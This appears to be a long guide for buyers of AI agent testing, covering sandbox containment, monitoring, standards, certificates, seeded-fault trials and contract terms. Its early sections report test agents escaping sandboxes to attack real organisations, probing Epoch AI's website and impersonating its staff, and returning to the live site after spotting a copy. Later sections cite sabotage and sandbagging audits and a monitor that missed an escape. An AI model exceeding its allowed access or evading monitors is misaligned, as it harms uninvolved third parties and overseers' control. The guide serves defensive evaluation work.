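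Incentives explain the slow disclosure better. In early August, The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reported that the company declined to say whether other clients were affected. Irregular later said it had told the relevant developers in late July, so it presumably already knew about Google. Its contracts may have required silence. Even without such a clause, a vendor with a few very large customers has good reason to let them decide when to disclose.

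The fault reached four developers because they shared a vendor, but this also meant Irregular could alert the others once Anthropic had found the problem. A shared vendor doesn't provide several independent inspections. For months, none of the four had tested the sandbox, although a buyer who saw four famous customers on a vendor's website might reasonably suppose that at least one had.

The organisations that the models attacked had no contract with anyone involved. Unless those organisations sue or a regulator intervenes, the vendor and the developer bear only part of the losses from an escape, so both have less reason to pay for containment than the danger warrants.

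### Five checks

| Check | What to ask for | How it might have helped in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test outgoing connections before each run | A dated log in which every attempt failed | It would have revealed the open connection |
| Write down who controls each connection | A list, with a named person for each entry | Anthropic and Irregular would have found their misunderstanding |
| Monitor runs live | A demonstration of the alarm | Anthropic's affected runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, long enough to stop them |
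| Screen names | The date of the last search for each made-up name | It would probably have found the matching address |
| Agree on who notifies third parties | Names, deputies and a deadline | Victims might have heard sooner |

The connection test is a small program inside the sandbox that tries to reach several outside addresses. If any attempt succeeds, the run doesn't start. At ten seconds a run, checking 5,000 runs takes about 14 hours of computing, or less than ten minutes if 100 machines share the work. The vendor should occasionally open a connection on purpose to make sure the program detects it.

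A shop needs this check too, even though its refund agent isn't trying to break into anything. If someone leaves a working password for the real payment system in the twin, practice refunds will go to real cards. If the copied records contain real email addresses, 2,000 test runs could send customers 2,000 confusing messages. The shop should test whether the twin can reach the real payment system, the shop's mail server, or the wider internet.

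This test finds a connection that somebody left open, but it won't find a flaw that an agent could exploit to escape, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic now asks outside testers who run models without the usual cyber safeguards to first have the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access. It also asks them to allow only one outside connection by default, to the model itself, and to confirm that every task has a solution, since agents given impossible tasks tend to look outside the environment. Prompts should tell the agent not to use the internet, rather than tell it that there is no internet, because that statement can turn out to be false and the agent may then mistake real systems for part of the exercise.

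Live monitoring should start with network traffic. In an environment meant to have no internet access, any successful connection to a public address is a fault, whatever the agent is doing, so an alarm on outgoing traffic should rarely be wrong. Monitoring transcripts is harder because, as Irregular points out, it is difficult to pick out a real attack among thousands of simulated ones. A transcript monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless runs would have raised about 1,410 false alarms over Anthropic's 141,006 runs, which included six real incidents. Staff who read a random 1% of the transcripts would have had about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six.

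An alarm on traffic is also harder to mislead with a model's reasoning. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Even a correct review the next morning would have come too late, since the malicious package was online for only about an hour.

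Some tests need material from the internet. The vendor can store copies inside the sandbox, or allow connections only to a short list of addresses. AISI is building finer controls of this kind into its mock networks and now requires staff to justify internet access for each test.

Vendors can avoid most name clashes. Internet standards reserve a few web address endings, including ".test" and ".invalid", so nobody can register an address that uses them. An agent may recognise these endings as signs of a test, so a vendor that wants realistic names can register the addresses itself. Vendors need to search for other made-up names again before each round of testing, because someone may have started using them since the last one.

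### Telling the people affected

A buyer can't assume that the vendor will quickly decide whom to tell during an emergency. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on a Friday and contacted the affected organisations the following Monday, which is a long delay if an agent has copied a company's passwords.

The vendor often controls the logs and may know about a fault first. It could agree to warn any affected organisation within 24 hours, and the buyer could agree to do so if the vendor doesn't. The vendor should simultaneously warn other customers who use the same environment, which it can do without naming the customer whose agent got out. The contract can make these promises binding.

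A smaller vendor, Trajectory Labs, gave a better example of disclosure after three incidents in October 2026. According to *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026), Trajectory had given agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for answers on Epoch AI's live website, probed it for weaknesses and impersonated Epoch's staff. When Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, they worked out that it was a copy and twice went back to the real one. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that the agents accessed no private data.

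Trajectory and Epoch published separate accounts on the same day, so readers could compare the vendor's version with that of the organisation its agents had targeted. Trajectory disclosed that oversight had lapsed when a manager went on medical leave, which is a good reason to name a deputy for every duty on the list. Epoch proposed three minimum standards for the industry: informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards. Neely argues that knowing the other side would publish encouraged openness more than any law did. That may be true of this case, but most of the organisations affected by Irregular's tests have remained anonymous, and some victims may never find out what happened.

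A useful report needs material that only the vendor or developer has. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that existing reporting relies largely on public information, which leaves out an agent's reasoning and browsing history. The vendor should therefore keep full logs of every run, including network traffic, long enough to investigate faults that go unnoticed for months. If it deleted logs after 90 days, there would be little left to examine in August from an incident in January.

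Before signing, a buyer can ask whether the vendor's agents have ever reached a real system, and how the vendor knows. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised more detail. A vendor should also be able to say how many runs it searched and which ones it left out, since Anthropic's first search missed an incident in transcripts it hadn't included. The buyer can also check outside reports such as Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, which collects cases of agents acting on the public internet, including some that tried to get around websites' restrictions during benchmark runs.

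## What the existing standards and certificates attest

A vendor that can't produce a paired test or a log of blocked connections may offer a certificate instead. A genuine certificate may cover something other than the testing environment, so a buyer needs to know what the certifier examined.

iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* describes a European review that treats products, processes, management systems, organisations and people as separate things to assess. For tests of agents, five claims matter: that other evaluators can run the environment, that a laboratory is competent, that an evaluator is independent of the developer, that a company has an orderly process for managing AI, and that a particular agent passed particular tests.

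The first four claims can all be true of a bad test. Suppose again that the refund agent fails on gift-card orders and the copied ledger contains hardly any of them. The vendor can still write the tasks in a format that any laboratory can run, a competent laboratory can run them correctly, an evaluator with no ties to the developer can report the results honestly, and the vendor can document every step. The report will probably still show no failures, because none of these people had to compare the ledger with the shop's real orders. The fifth claim is more useful because somebody has at least run the agent, but it helps only if the tests resemble the shop's refunds.

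### Compatible tasks and competent laboratories

METR's format for agent tasks is a compatibility standard. It specifies each task's instructions, set-up and scoring so that one organisation can run another's tasks. PulseAugur's *METR releases standard for portable AI agent evaluation tasks* reports that more than 1,000 tasks use the format and that its adopters include the UK's AI institute. The format helps a company that wants a second evaluator to repeat a test. But a faulty grader is transferred along with its task, so if it passes an agent that does nothing in one laboratory, it will do the same in another.

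ISO/IEC 17025, last revised in 2017, is the international standard for testing laboratories of all kinds. An accreditation body sends assessors to examine a laboratory's staff, equipment, records and methods. The laboratory has to validate any method it invents and estimate the uncertainty in its results. Accreditation covers only the tests listed in a document called the scope, so a laboratory accredited to measure radio emissions from phones has not shown that it can test agents. Even a laboratory with agent tests in its scope may only have shown that it can accurately measure how an agent does on 400 scenarios, which someone else may have chosen.

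AI evaluators do not yet have an established accreditation scheme. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites surveys in which auditors lacked shared standards, tools and legal protection. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme with tiers and specialities, and a second body to audit the auditors. In September, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposed one organisation to accredit and fund evaluators. According to the proposal, safety claims rely entirely on tests by developers or by assessors they select. This is slightly overstated, because METR has tested DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download, without the company's involvement, as reported in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

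### AEF-1 and the evaluator's independence

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for outside evaluations, on 4 December 2025. The Forum has twelve member organisations. Transluce founded and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance*.

SecureBio, a member that tests models for biological risks and helped to write AEF-1, explains how it complies. It asks for a model as close as possible to the version customers will get, plus one without safety filters, and says publicly if its access was inadequate. It sometimes asks companies to cover its costs and sometimes charges nothing, but never accepts money that depends on the results. It discloses the funding and other possible conflicts of interest. Developers see its reports early and can ask it to remove confidential information, but not unfavourable findings. SecureBio states whether any cuts affect its conclusions.

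METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to say this, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much of the conclusion they have to take on trust.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out several gaps in the rules on conflicts of interest. One question on the checklist is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. Somebody who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about the previous 48 months. During METR's assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR still answered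 no. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own list of disclosures as evidence, so METR apparently told its readers more than the question required.

Disclosure is also weaker than recusal, which means stepping aside from a decision. The American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology let an expert with a relevant financial tie discuss a medical guideline but not vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. An evaluator could similarly let someone in job talks with a developer help design tasks but not grade the runs or sign the report.

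AEF-1 bars a developer from controlling its evaluator but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, in which Anthropic invested in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds shares, AEF-1 would call for Goodfire to disclose them but wouldn't bar it from assessing OpenAI. Nobody has shown that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The investment would make a harsh finding about OpenAI a little less convincing and a favourable one a little more convincing.

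*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, an earlier post (Bak-Coleman, 2026), objects to the Forum's members themselves, many of which share charitable funders and employ people who used to work for developers. Shared funders probably influence which risks the members study more than how strictly they grade a refund task. Staff ties to former colleagues are a more direct worry, and a buyer can ask where the evaluation staff have worked.

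*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a later open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, goes further and calls for embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. This condition would exclude a vendor from evaluating a developer that buys its training environments. Anthropic's choice of Accenture, the largest user of its coding agent, is also hard to reconcile with this condition.

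A formally independent assessor can also rely heavily on the developer's evidence. METR (2026) took no payment for its preliminary pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. It ran a few tests itself, but its main evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could also edit the summary, which METR then approved.

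SecureBio keeps holdouts, plants marker text in its tests to detect leaks, withholds solutions from developers and publishes corrections. It lists all four practices as additions to AEF-1. They are more relevant to the quality of a test than most of the questions about money, so a buyer who receives a completed AEF-1 checklist should ask about them separately.

### Guidance on running the tests

*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is a guide for outside evaluators written jointly by public AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union. UK AISI announced it on 23 July 2026. Under the guide, an evaluator first decides what the test is for, then defines the ability to be measured and checks that the chosen tasks measure it. The evaluator then chooses the settings, does trial runs to draw out the model's best performance,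 runs the full test and looks for bugs.

Much of the guide's advice is sound. The guide tells evaluators to read test items by hand where they can, compare automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample, and record every change they make to the method. It also says that test conditions should resemble real use as far as is practical.

The guide covers only automatic tests of models that use existing questions. It leaves out tests of agents, advice on building new tests and the interpretation of results. A test of the refund agent falls outside its scope on all three counts, because the agent uses tools, the shop's evaluator wrote the scenarios, and the shop needs to know what the score means for its refunds. The guide says many of its practices also apply to agents, but it refers readers elsewhere for agent reliability and sandbox set-up, including to the checklist by Zhu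 and colleagues. A vendor that advertises compliance should therefore explain what it did about the parts the guide omits. According to UK AISI, the network's members also haven't settled what evaluators should disclose or how flexible a report template should be.

The guide builds on NIST AI 800-2, a US document on automated benchmark tests, which was still an initial public draft when the network cited it. In February 2026 NIST also began an initiative on standards for AI agents, mainly for security and for letting agents work together. It is preparing a "zero draft" on testing and evaluating AI, a preliminary text for standards bodies to develop. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) lists that draft among the consortium's six task groups. Neither the guide nor this NIST work gives a vendor a certificate to display.

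OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (29 May 2026) is more useful for agents. It asks evaluators to state which claim a test supports, exactly which system they tested and how they looked for misleading results. In one of its examples, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After people reviewed the runs and excluded successes that came from exploiting the tests, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. In another example, from a test by the UK institute, raising the limit on how much text a model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) improved performance by up to 59%. If the shop's agent runs with a lower limit than it had in the test, it may stop before finishing refunds that it completed for the evaluator.

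In the guidance, OpenAI also asks evaluators who measure its models' abilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding agent. This is reasonable because customers are likely to use the models that way, and a bare connection can understate what a model can do. But OpenAI also suggests Codex's open-source version as a shared set-up for comparing different companies' models, and a rival's model might do better with different software around it. OpenAI recognises that a separate set-up for each model would be ideal but considers it impractical.

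### Assurance levels for audits of developers

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to indicate how much confidence an audit of a leading developer deserves. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies and can mainly describe a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor needs more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and looks more broadly at how the company handles risk. At AAL-3, the auditor takes still less for granted. At AAL-4, the auditor should be able to rule out significant deception by the company.

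In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the best level that current practice achieved, though its low number could lead a buyer to think it poor. They recommended it as a baseline for all leading systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, so an evaluator that offers an AAL-3 audit should have to explain what has changed.

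More than 40 authors proposed the levels, and nobody issues them as certificates yet. The lead author is Miles Brundage, whose organisation, AVERI, started the same month. He previously led policy research at OpenAI, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

From a high level, the shop would learn a good deal about the developer but little about its own agent. An auditor could examine how a company trains and protects its model without seeing the shop's instructions, permissions or gift-card orders. But any agent test could usefully adopt the proposal's rule that each finding should state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. A report on the refund agent that assumes version 4.2 and a $30 limit would expire on the day the shop raises the limit to $100.

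### Certificates for a company's process

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning a company's policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling AI. To be certified, the company pays a certification body to audit them. ISO/IEC 42006, from July 2025, sets requirements for the certification bodies. Schellman, an auditing firm, says it was the first firm accredited by ANAB, a US accreditation body, to certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001.

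A certificate therefore depends on three checks: ANAB examines Schellman, Schellman examines the vendor, and the vendor examines its own products. Neither ANAB nor Schellman has to run an agent. A good process might require the vendor to check its replicas for drift every week, and the auditor could confirm that staff hold the meetings and keep the records, but a replica could still be wrong about time-outs. A SOC 2 report, which business buyers often request, has a similar limit because it covers a service company's security controls over a stated period.

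### AIUC-1 and its insurance

AIUC-1 certifies individual agents. The start-up AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025 with $15 million in seed funding and a plan to sell insurance alongside it. According to Fortune (2025), AIUC argues that insurance can push companies towards safer practices where regulation is hard to get right and voluntary promises are weak.

An auditor reviews the agent's code, settings and logs, and the agent is then tested with thousands of hostile prompts, according to Sensiba, an auditing firm with provisional accreditation. AIUC updates the standard every quarter. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* estimates that a company with good AI procedures may need only 5 to 10 weeks to get the certificate. Auditors are not allowed to also help applicants prepare, according to a vendor's listing on AWS, which showed a single accredited auditor in February 2026.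 This rule removes one conflict of interest, since auditors would otherwise be assessing their own advice.

Other conflicts of interest remain. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* notes that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors and has an insurance business. AIUC also runs the technical tests. Each applicant chooses its own auditor and has some say over which tools and uses the assessment covers.

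Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports the first insurance policy based on the AIUC-1 certificate. ElevenLabs makes voice agents, which underwent more than 5,000 simulated attacks for certification. Mindgard names ElevenLabs among the companies that gave technical advice on the standard. The first insured company therefore helped to write the test, though that doesn't make the result wrong.

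If an agent resists 5,000 independent attacks, the shop can be 95% confident that similar attacks succeed less than 0.06% of the time. This would be useful, because customers will try to trick the agent. But the shop would learn almost nothing about whether the agent refunds $30 or $80 to an honest customer with one broken item.

As with crash tests, insurance can improve AIUC's incentives only if AIUC bears the losses. Suppose, for illustration, that AIUC would earn $50,000 from certifying and insuring an agent, and that certifying a faulty one adds $200,000 to expected claims. AIUC would then make more money by refusing the certificate only if it pays more than a quarter of those claims. A buyer can ask who pays the claims and what share AIUC pays. It should also ask about the policy's limit, whether the policy covers the shop or only the agent's developer, and whether wrong refunds count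 as a loss.

### Who wrote the rules

| Document | Who wrote it and who paid | Who checks compliance | After a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's task format | METR, a nonprofit | Whoever runs the task | The task may not run elsewhere |
| ISO/IEC 17025, 42001 and 42006 | Committees of national standards bodies, with experts whose employers often pay for their time; applicants pay for audits | Accreditation and certification bodies | Time to correct the fault, then possible loss of the certificate |
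| AEF-1 | The Forum's members, many with charitable money | The evaluator completes its own checklist | Apparently only a loss of trust |
| The network's best practice and NIST AI 800-2 | Public institutes, with public money | Nobody | Nothing, since both are voluntary |
| AAL-1 to AAL-4 | Brundage and colleagues, presumably with their employers' money | Nobody yet | Findings should lapse when their assumptions fail |
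| OpenAI's guidance | OpenAI | Readers of the report | No stated penalty, though OpenAI chooses its evaluators |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC, with its investors' money and other companies' advice | Auditors that AIUC accredits, and AIUC | No certificate, and no insurance based on it |

The same people and companies are behind several of these documents. Brundage and colleagues include two people from AIUC, and one of them, Rajiv Dattani, sits on METR's board, according to Bak-Coleman. OpenAI takes part in the ISO committee on AI and in NIST's consortium, according to its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. It also helped found the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards into practical criteria for assessors. BriefGlance's *Appia Foundation Launches to Forge a Standard for Verifiable AI Trust* (2026) dates the launch to 17 June and lists Google and Microsoft among the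 foundation's six backers.

Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and developers know things about their agents that outsiders don't. But it lends some support to the worry that early standards will suit those who write them. Developers are also commenting on the government's draft. The Frontier Model Forum, an association they support, drew on its member firms' expertise for its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025). Abdu and Jacobs argue that policymakers already invoke AI evaluations as if they were standards, which normally emerge from deliberation and consensus. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public.

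Supporters of early standards reply that buyers can't compare results without them. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, whose author wrote OpenAI's critique of SWE-bench Verified, points out that people treat scores as comparable even when the test conditions were fundamentally different. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* makes the same complaint about audits. A shop with reports from two vendors can't tell whether the higher-scoring agent is better or merely had more attempts.

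OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro for only five months, which is a good reason not to standardise the tests themselves yet. An international standard usually takes about three years to write. If one had named SWE-Bench Pro, evaluators might have had to keep using it long after its faults were known. AIUC's quarterly updates avoid this problem, but they also mean that two agents with the same certificate may have passed different tests.

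BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* suggests dividing the work as ISAE 3000 does, a general standard accountants use to check claims that go beyond financial accounts. The standard sets out who owns the thing under examination, who measures it, who commissions the work and who gives the opinion. In BABL AI's view, AI still lacks the criteria to judge against.

It makes sense to standardise what reports disclose now, and to wait longer before standardising test methods. A weak compulsory test would do more harm than a useless reporting rule, because every agent that passed it would get undeserved credit, while the rule would only add a few unnecessary pages to reports. The criteria for a good test will also differ between a shop and a hospital, so a general certificate is unlikely to replace the buyer's own questions.

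| Certificate or statement shown | What it proves, if accurate | What the buyer must still ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks in METR's format | Other evaluators can run them | Does the grader reject bad refunds? Does the copy match our system? |
| ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation | The laboratory is competent at the tests in its scope | Is this test in the scope? Who chose the scenarios, and from what list? |
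| A completed AEF-1 checklist | The evaluator has answered set questions about access, money and control | Any recent jobs, job offers or shares held by competitors? Who has seen the tasks? |
| "Follows the network's best practice" | The evaluator says it followed good practice for automatic tests of models | How did you handle tools, the sandbox and scenarios you wrote yourselves? |
| A report that follows OpenAI's guidance | Readers can see the claim, the system tested and the checks on the result | Was it our version, with our instructions and spending limits? |
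| An audit at AAL-1 or AAL-2 | An auditor examined the developer to a stated depth | Which assumptions still hold? What did the auditor see of our agent? |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | The company has a process for managing AI | Does it cover this product? May we see the latest fidelity and containment results? |
| ISO/IEC 42006 compliance | The certification body meets requirements for auditing such processes | Who has tested the agent itself? |
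| An AIUC-1 certificate | A particular agent met one edition of the standard | Which version and tools? How often does it get ordinary refunds right? Who pays if it doesn't? |

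## How a buyer can run a trial and write the contract

Before signing anything, the shop can give the vendor some faulty refund agents to test and measure how many it catches, which no certificate shows.

Suppose a shop's AI agent prepares refunds and an employee approves each one. The shop wants to let the agent issue refunds of up to $100 without approval. These make up nearly all of its 20,000 refunds a month. It is considering a one-year testing contract for $50,000.

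### Setting the threshold first

According to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), people who evaluate AI systems often start from the data they have rather than the decision they need to make. The shop therefore first writes down its decision and the four kinds of mistake it wants to avoid: wrong amounts, refunds sent twice or to the wrong card, actions the agent has no permission to take, and false statements to customers.

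*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) recommends a similar document for software that AI agents write. A person approves it before any code exists, so the builder can't adjust the requirements to fit the result. The document also lists open questions, which for the shop might include whether someone who received an item as a gift can claim the refund.

Next, the shop works out how good the test has to be. Approving a refund takes about a minute, so at $24 an hour, dropping the approvals would save $8,000 a month. The shop estimates that a serious fault would go unnoticed for three months and cost $240,000, mostly from exposed customer data. The shop would save $24,000 in those three months, so the launch makes sense only if the chance of a serious fault is below 10%.

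From its experience with other software, the shop guesses that the chance is now 30%. If a test catches a share *d* of faulty agents and wrongly flags a share *f* of sound ones, the chance of a fault after a pass is

0.3(1 − *d*) ÷ [0.3(1 − *d*) + 0.7(1 − *f*)].

If *f* is 15%, *d* has to be at least 78% to bring the chance below 10%. The shop rounds 78% up to 80% and requires the vendor to find at least 32 of 40 planted faults and flag no more than 3 of 20 sound agents. A vendor that finds 65% of faults on average has about a 3% chance of finding 32 or more.

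The 30% is the weakest number here. If the shop had started from 50%, the vendor would need to find 91% of the faults. But the shop should settle on a number and date the page before the trial, because a buyer who likes the vendor and sees a score of 30 will be tempted to decide afterward that 75% is enough.

### Hiding faulty agents among sound ones

The trial has six steps:

1. Collect past incidents. These can include mistakes by staff, errors that staff caught in the agent's work, and published accounts of other agents' failures.
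2. Build 40 faulty versions of the agent, ten for each kind of mistake, and change one thing in each. One version might lack the 30-day rule, while another can open every customer's card details. The shop can usually change the instructions, tools and permissions, but not the underlying model.
3. Run each faulty version until it makes the intended mistake, and replace any that never does.
4. Build 20 sound versions with harmless changes, such as a synonym in the instructions.
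5. Give all 60 versions random names and have someone outside the project keep the key. The vendor shouldn't know how many are faulty.
6. Have the vendor run its standard test on every version and give a verdict with reasons before anyone opens the key.

The buyer should count a planted defect as found only if the vendor's reasons describe it. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a trial with 65 planted defects and 69 clean controls, in which an AI reviewer rejected 46 of the defects, 44 for the right reason. The models that caught the most defects also rejected the most controls, but most of their objections to the controls named real weaknesses. The buyer should read each apparent false alarm before counting it against the vendor.

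If each faulty version takes two hours to build and check, and each sound one takes an hour, the shop needs 100 hours of work, or $6,000 at $60 an hour. If the vendor's standard test has 100 scenarios and each run costs 50 cents, the 6,000 runs cost another $3,000.

### Reading the result

Suppose the vendor finds 26 of the 40 faults and flags three sound versions:

| Kind of fault | Planted | Found |
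| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong amount | 10 | 10 |
| Refund sent twice or to the wrong card | 10 | 7 |
| Action without permission | 10 | 3 |
| False statement to the customer | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 40 | 26 |

The detection rate is 65% (95% confidence interval about 50% to 78%), and the false-alarm rate is 15% (about 5% to 36%). The vendor missed the threshold, and bad luck is an unlikely explanation. A vendor that really finds 80% of faults would find 26 or fewer only about 2% of the time. If the shop's own agent passed this test, the chance of a serious fault would fall from 30% to 15%, which is still too high.

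The total also doesn't show the worst weakness, which is that the vendor found only three of the ten permission faults, the ones most likely to expose customer data. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) demonstrated this effect in *Layer-Isolated Evaluation* by planting faults in a food-ordering agent. Six of the faults lowered the overall pass rate by only 1.7 to 5.9 points, but lowered the pass rate in the affected category by 25 to 91 points. The shop should ask for the results and the number of tests in each category, because a category with no tests would also show no failures.

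Permission faults are hard to find. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, planted 1,084 faults in ten systems of cooperating agents. One fault, in a seat-booking system, removed the rule that stopped the agent for general questions from changing a booking. Customers would still get good answers, so a test that only checks whether the agent completes its tasks could easily miss the fault.

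In 177 cases, the fault could lead an agent to use a tool that the original rules forbade. Tests in the style of ordinary task benchmarks caught only about half of these, because an agent seldom takes a forbidden action unless someone asks for it. A complete set of tests, which tried every forbidden combination of agent and tool, caught all of them, but this was guaranteed because Kahani and Bagherzadeh counted only the faults that such tests could reveal. Even so, for each thing the refund agent must not do, the vendor should write a scenario in which a customer asks for it.

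The vendor can then try again with 40 new faults. The shop should limit the vendor to two attempts, since one that keeps trying will eventually pass by luck.

### What the trial can't find

A seeded-fault trial measures only how well a vendor finds the kinds of faults that somebody thought to plant. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), which tests software checkers with seeded defects, acknowledges the same limitation. Suppose 70% of the serious faults in real agents resemble the planted ones. A vendor that finds 65% of those but only 20% of the rest has a true detection rate of about 52%. The buyer can reduce this problem by asking an outsider, such as a fraud investigator, to design some of the faults.

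How a fault got into an agent can also affect how easy it is to find. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an automated investigator had ten guesses at the hidden behaviour of each of 56 models. With the best tool, it succeeded 58% of the time. The rate was about 87% for one group of models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but the tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations. The shop plants its faults by editing instructions and permissions, so it may learn little from its trial about faults that arose in the model's training.

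No published trial appears to have tested a commercial vendor for a deployer in this way. The closest match is an experiment at Anthropic. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) hid three models trained to sabotage the company's work among two sound ones. An auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. An automated tool alone exposed only one saboteur, because the evidence against the other two got lost in its summary of some 2,100 transcripts. The auditor found that evidence by reading the transcripts the tool had scored as most worrying. A buyer should therefore ask whether a person at the vendor reads any transcripts, and which ones.

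These saboteurs had not learned to hide their sabotage. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team at the UK AI Security Institute built models to fool the testers. At first, the testers classified only one of five models correctly and flagged all three sound ones. Most refund faults will be accidents, which are probably easier to find.

### Terms to ask for

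The shop should negotiate the contract before telling the vendor whether it passed the trial, while the vendor still has a reason to be flexible. Most of the last column is a rough estimate because the available data on signed contracts mainly cover liability.

| Term | Reason | A small buyer's chances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw logs of every run, available for a year | Someone else can regrade the runs or investigate a fault that surfaces months later | Fair |
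| A right to publish the results | Other buyers can learn from them, and the vendor has more to lose from a bad test | Poor |
| A right to take scenarios and logs elsewhere | A second vendor can repeat the test | Fair |
| Disclosure of interests, updated yearly | The vendor may gain a new investor or customer | Good |
| Notice of changes to the copied software, tasks or grader | A score may rise because the test got easier | Fair |
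| Notice of incidents within 24 hours | The shop may have to warn customers or change passwords | Good |
| A fee that doesn't depend on whether the agent passes | The vendor gains nothing directly from a lenient verdict | Good |
| A right to plant faults without warning | The vendor can't save its best staff for the trial | Fair |
| Liability above a year's fees | The vendor bears some of the cost of careless work | Poor |

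Logs matter for grading as well as for later investigations. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) compared graders on 637 pairs of faulty and clean runs. When one grader saw only the agent's final reply, it flagged 51% of the faulty runs and 68% of the clean ones, which is worse than guessing. With the full log, it flagged 84% and 13%. A new grader that checks each claim against the log and the final records flagged 97% and 2%, at 21 cents a run. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI and they designed the new grader themselves, but the comparison of the older grader with and without logs doesn't depend on that.

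The incidents at Irregular show why the contract should also cover notification. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler suggests that companies also ask their model providers to report incidents that begin at a vendor the companies have no contract with. The shop should put a notification clause in both its testing contract and its contract with the agent's developer. An appendix to the testing contract should list the connection test and other containment checks, with a date for each.

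The developer's licence may also restrict what the shop can publish. In its *Enterprise Terms of Service*, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, forbids business customers to publish benchmarks or performance information. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that six restrict benchmarking. Cohere does so explicitly, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products that could extend to benchmarking. A shop that tests its own refund agent is hardly a competitor, but a vendor that also builds agents might be, so the shop should get the developer's written permission for its chosen vendor.

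A contract can also be too precise. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses agreements between developers and outside evaluators, warns that overly restrictive terms could keep evaluators from pursuing unexpected findings. The shop could set aside a tenth of the vendor's hours to investigate anything that looks odd.

### Liability and other terms a small buyer won't get

Common Paper's *2026 SaaS Contract Benchmark Report* (2026) analyses contracts for online software that companies signed using its standard forms. In 96% of them, the general limit on liability is one year's fees or a similar total of fees paid. For the shop, that would be $50,000, about a fifth of what it expects a serious fault to cost. Only 2.7% of contracts double the limit for certain claims. The share with unlimited liability for some claims rose from 1.1% to 10.2% in a year, but mostly for extreme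 cases such as fraud and gross negligence, neither of which an honest vendor commits by missing 14 of 40 faults.

Warranties are also scarce. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* reports that 17% of the AI contracts in one sample promised that the product would match its documentation, compared with 42% of contracts for online software overall. Honigman's *AI Insurance Gap* warns that a vendor's insurance may not pay out on a claim about AI, so the shop should ask to see the policy's exclusions as well as the certificate of insurance.

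According to Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts*, sophisticated buyers are pushing for audit rights, performance warranties and liability tied to outcomes, and vendors are resisting some of these. A shop that spends $50,000 a year has little bargaining power. It might have more success asking for a narrower promise, such as a refund of half a year's fees if the vendor falls below the threshold in a later seeded-fault trial. The vendor would then pay for its own poor detection, which it can control, rather than for the agent's mistakes.

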